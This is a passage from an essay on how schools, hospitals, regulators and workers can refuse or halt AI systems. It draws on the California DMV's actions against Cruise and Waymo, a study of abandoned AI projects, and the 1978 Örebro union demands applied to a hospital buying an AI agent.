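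It is too early to tell whether the ban will last. New York blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, a few weeks after Los Angeles, and other districts followed. By May, the New York schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. The 2026 policy has more organised support than the 2023 block had. But a product is harder to refuse once people depend on it, as another vote in the city shows. New York's school board failed to approve a $1.65 million contract with Oracle in August 2026, but had approved it by early October. Some members backed it reluctantly after officials warned of disruption, according to Zimmerman (2026), in *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval*.

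Employers and hospitals can refuse in the same way, by not buying an AI system or by ceasing to use it. They can also collect the knowledge they need to refuse. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that gathers doctors' notes on the mistakes of an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments. A doctor who corrects one prescription sees a single mistake, but many such notes together could show that the program tends to make mistakes when patients must take medicines on a schedule. The hospital can then warn its staff and press the supplier to fix the problem. But the hospital holds this power, and its staff share it only where a law or agreement says so, as in Germany. One hospital's refusal also makes little difference to the company that developed the underlying model.

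California's rules for driverless cars go further, because a public authority controls each stage. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Companies that carry paying passengers also need permission from the Public Utilities Commission. Cities have no veto. In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours, although city officials, including the fire chief, objected. Firefighters had complained that the cars got in the way of emergency crews.

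In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars that month, which shows that the state could withdraw permission quickly after giving it. The accident does not prove the city right, because it was not the kind of failure the fire chief had warned of.

The DMV used this power against Waymo on 11 November 2026, after three of the company's cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame and another appeared to try to get around police officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. It now found that the driverless cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" on freeways, and barred them there until Waymo could demonstrate effective corrections (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*,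 2026). The order covers both driverless testing and public service (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt at the construction site and no collision had occurred (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It was also working with the state to resume the service. Although the order applied only in California, the company stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

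Much about this gate would suit advanced AI. The DMV did not have to wait for an injury, and it restricted the dangerous use while the cars kept running on city streets. Waymo has to show that it has solved the problem before it can resume that use. The order also protects construction workers, who are not Waymo's customers and whom a vote among passengers would probably have overlooked. But the workers did not hold the power themselves, and a regulator may also approve a system over the objections of people who have to work around it, as happened in San Francisco.

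A freeway ban is also easier to enforce than a limit on a general model. Regulators can see whether a car is on the freeway, but a chatbot's answer about medicine may look much like its answer about cooking. A regulator could still restrict specific functions, such as an agent's ability to send messages without approval, or require a company to keep minors from using a new model.

### Why organisations drop AI systems

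Refusals like these are among the cases in which organisations stop building or using an AI system. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned a system. They also surveyed people who develop or manage AI systems, 28 of whom gave usable answers.

In the public cases, 85 percent of the organisations abandoned the system after putting it into use. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, played a part in 81 of the 91 cases. Pressure or criticism from affected people, experts, campaigners and the press played a part in about half (48 according to the study's text, 45 according to a table). Legal concerns contributed to nearly 40.

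This is fairly good evidence that outside objections can end a system, but mostly after it has caused trouble in public. The database overstates how much objections matter and how late they come, because it collects controversies, and unreleased systems rarely cause any. The survey's 28 participants described 12 abandoned systems and 5 more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. For these 17 cases they mostly cited technical difficulties, a lack of money or skills, and changes in the organisation. Feedback from affected people came up in 8 and ethical concerns in only 3. The sample is too small to show how common each reason is, but it suggests that many systems end for reasons that outsiders never hear about.

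The practical lesson for anyone who wants to stop a system is to include money in the argument. Chappidi and Singh give the example of Alpaca, a Stanford University language model criticised for spreading misinformation. When the university took it offline, its spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of running it. Chappidi and Singh suggest that organisations might find it easier to justify consulting people early if they considered the cost of abandoning a system later.

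Few of the participants knew of a formal procedure for deciding whether to build a system. In the five cases where development continued against a participant's judgement, the participant lacked the power to stop it. One had warned that a system might invent facts, but the client wanted a product with AI in it. A right to refuse would help such people only if they held it themselves or could take their concerns to someone who did.

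Abandoned systems also often come back. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to run it. Uber ended its driverless tests in Tempe, Arizona, and resumed testing in Pittsburgh. Several of the survey's participants expected their organisations to return to an abandoned project when they had more time or staff. A refusal therefore needs to state the conditions for reopening the question, as the DMV's order does for Waymo.

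### The Örebro demands, applied to AI

The seven demands the Örebro union made in 1978 allow a more detailed test of what could carry over to advanced AI. Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI agent that reads referrals, drafts discharge letters and books follow-up appointments under a nurse's login. The supplier built the agent on a general model licensed from an AI company. The table compares this purchase with the AI company's public release of the model.

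| Demand of 1978 | Hospital adopts an agent | Company releases a model |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate the directives before the project starts | Survives | Becomes consultation, because nobody can negotiate for all users |
| The union approves the design methods | Survives for testing and configuration, not for training the model | Survives for some tests, if a panel exists to approve them |
| Investigate jobs, skills and co-operation as well as cost | Survives, with patients added | Survives |
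| The union gets resources for its own investigation | Survives, if the contract gives access to the agent's records | Survives, if a panel exists to receive them |
| Count this cost as part of the investment | Survives | Survives, but probably only by law |
| Users take part in the design as a matter of course | Survives, and must continue through later updates | Survives for a sample of users |
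| Participants get the training the union considers necessary | Survives | Survives for the same sample |

The hospital can meet nearly all the demands through existing institutions. Before the hospital invites bids, managers and staff representatives could agree that the agent may draft discharge letters but not send them. Staff could then choose the test cases, including awkward ones a supplier would leave out, such as a patient with two doctors and conflicting prescriptions. The parties would agree on what error rate counted as failure, and then one ordinary ward would try the agent for three months with the old procedure still available.

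If the agent cost 10 million kroner over three years and two nurses spent half their time investigating it for six months, their pay would add roughly 4 percent to the cost. The nurses should consult home carers and patients as well as colleagues, since most of the harm from a bad discharge letter happens after the patient leaves the hospital.

The hospital's staff would have no say in how the AI company trained the model, and they could control what reached the ward only if the contract covered updates. The AI company may change the model every few months or retire it, leaving the staff's consent attached to a version that no longer existed. The contract could require the supplier to keep the old version available for a fixed period and to run the staff's test cases on each new one. Staff would then need to discuss only the updates that failed those tests or gave the agent new powers, and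 would not have to follow dozens of minor changes as the mechanics' committee at Schindler did.

For the general release, the demand for a broader investigation is the easiest to keep. A company can study what its model does to people's jobs, skills and relationships even if it has no one to negotiate with. The demands about money and training could also be met in a reduced form. A panel of a few hundred people could learn enough to question the company's tests, and it would cost very little compared with training a leading model. But a company has little reason to pay for a critic unless the law requires it or its competitors have to do the same.

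The demands that gave the Örebro union a share in the decision itself are much harder to apply to advanced AI. Negotiating directives and approving methods both require someone who can accept or refuse on behalf of the people affected and is accountable to them. The repair workers already had a local union whose leaders they could question at the next meeting. A legislature could give a panel the power to accept or refuse particular thresholds, such as those for how a chatbot treats people in a mental health crisis, but it would also have to decide who appoints the members and how the public can remove them.
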